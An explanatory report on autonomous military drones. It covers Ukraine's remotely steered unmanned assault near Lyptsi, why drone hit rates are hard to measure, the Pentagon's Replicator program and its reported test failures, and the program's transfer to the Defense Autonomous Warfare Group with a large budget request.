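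In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. CSIS calls this the first fully unmanned operation, which can mislead because people steered the machines remotely. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a drone programmer in Ukraine's National Guard more usefully describes the current technology as "task-level autonomy", such as tracking a target or steering the last stretch.

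Failures are also harder to record than successes. When a jammer cuts the link, the pilot loses the video and cannot see whether the drone hit unless another drone is watching. For example, if 100 guided drones attack and 40 hit, and observers confirm 30 of the hits but only 10 of the 60 misses, the recorded hit rate is 75%, while the true rate is 40%.

Even with complete records, the effect of the guidance software would be hard to measure, because crews choose when to use guided drones. They probably save them for valuable targets and for conditions in which the camera works. For a fair comparison, a unit would have to pick at random which attacks used the software. Few commanders would agree to this, since it could mean sending the drone they trust less against a tank.

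### What Replicator delivered

The Pentagon drew on Ukraine's experience with cheap drones when it announced Replicator in August 2023. The department promised to field thousands of inexpensive, expendable autonomous systems by August 2025 to offset China's advantage in numbers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026), the Pentagon sought about $1 billion for the program over three budget years.

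Replicator's first phase had delivered hundreds of drones by its deadline. T.S. Allen, who had directed that phase, gave the figure in *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline* (Maher, 2025), and several current and former officials suggested the same to DefenseScoop (2025). Officials told MeriTalk that thousands more were on contract, but the program had promised to field them. The exact number is secret, according to The Washington Times (2025), so "hundreds" could mean 200 or 900. By comparison, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about half a percent of the drones it built that year.

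Supporters argue that Replicator's main achievement was to change how the Pentagon buys equipment. But a Wall Street Journal investigation in September 2025 found that systems had repeatedly failed in tests, according to a summary by DroneXL (2025). The failures included drones that did not launch, uncrewed boats whose steering broke down and faulty software for identifying objects, according to the Ukrainian outlet Mezha. The Pentagon's inspector general announced a review in July 2024, but the Congressional Research Service still listed it as ongoing in January 2026, and no findings seem to have appeared since.

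The software for commanding mixed groups would have mattered most for collaborative autonomy, because without it Replicator's drones would be controlled separately. The Pentagon chose seven companies to support Replicator's autonomy and command systems, and an official said the second batch of purchases would probably focus on software that lets different systems work together. The Congressional Research Service describes these selections but no delivery, and there appears to be no public evidence that troops received working software of this kind.

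The Pentagon dissolved Replicator in late 2025 and moved its work to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), according to Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026). DAWG is part of Special Operations Command, the Pentagon told The Washington Times. It leads work on larger one-way attack drones, while the separate Drone Dominance effort handles small FPV drones, according to a March hearing transcript from the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026).

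For 2027 the administration asked Congress to raise the group's budget from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). That is about 240 times as much, but the increase exaggerates the growth in new work. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request consolidates oversight of all unmanned efforts, including purchases, maintenance and training. Most of the money would have to come through reconciliation, a special budget procedure, according to Breaking Defense (2026). DefenseScoop described officials as "tight-lipped" about the group's progress, and the Pentagon doesn't seem to have said how many aircraft it has delivered or whether it has finished the software for commanding them together.
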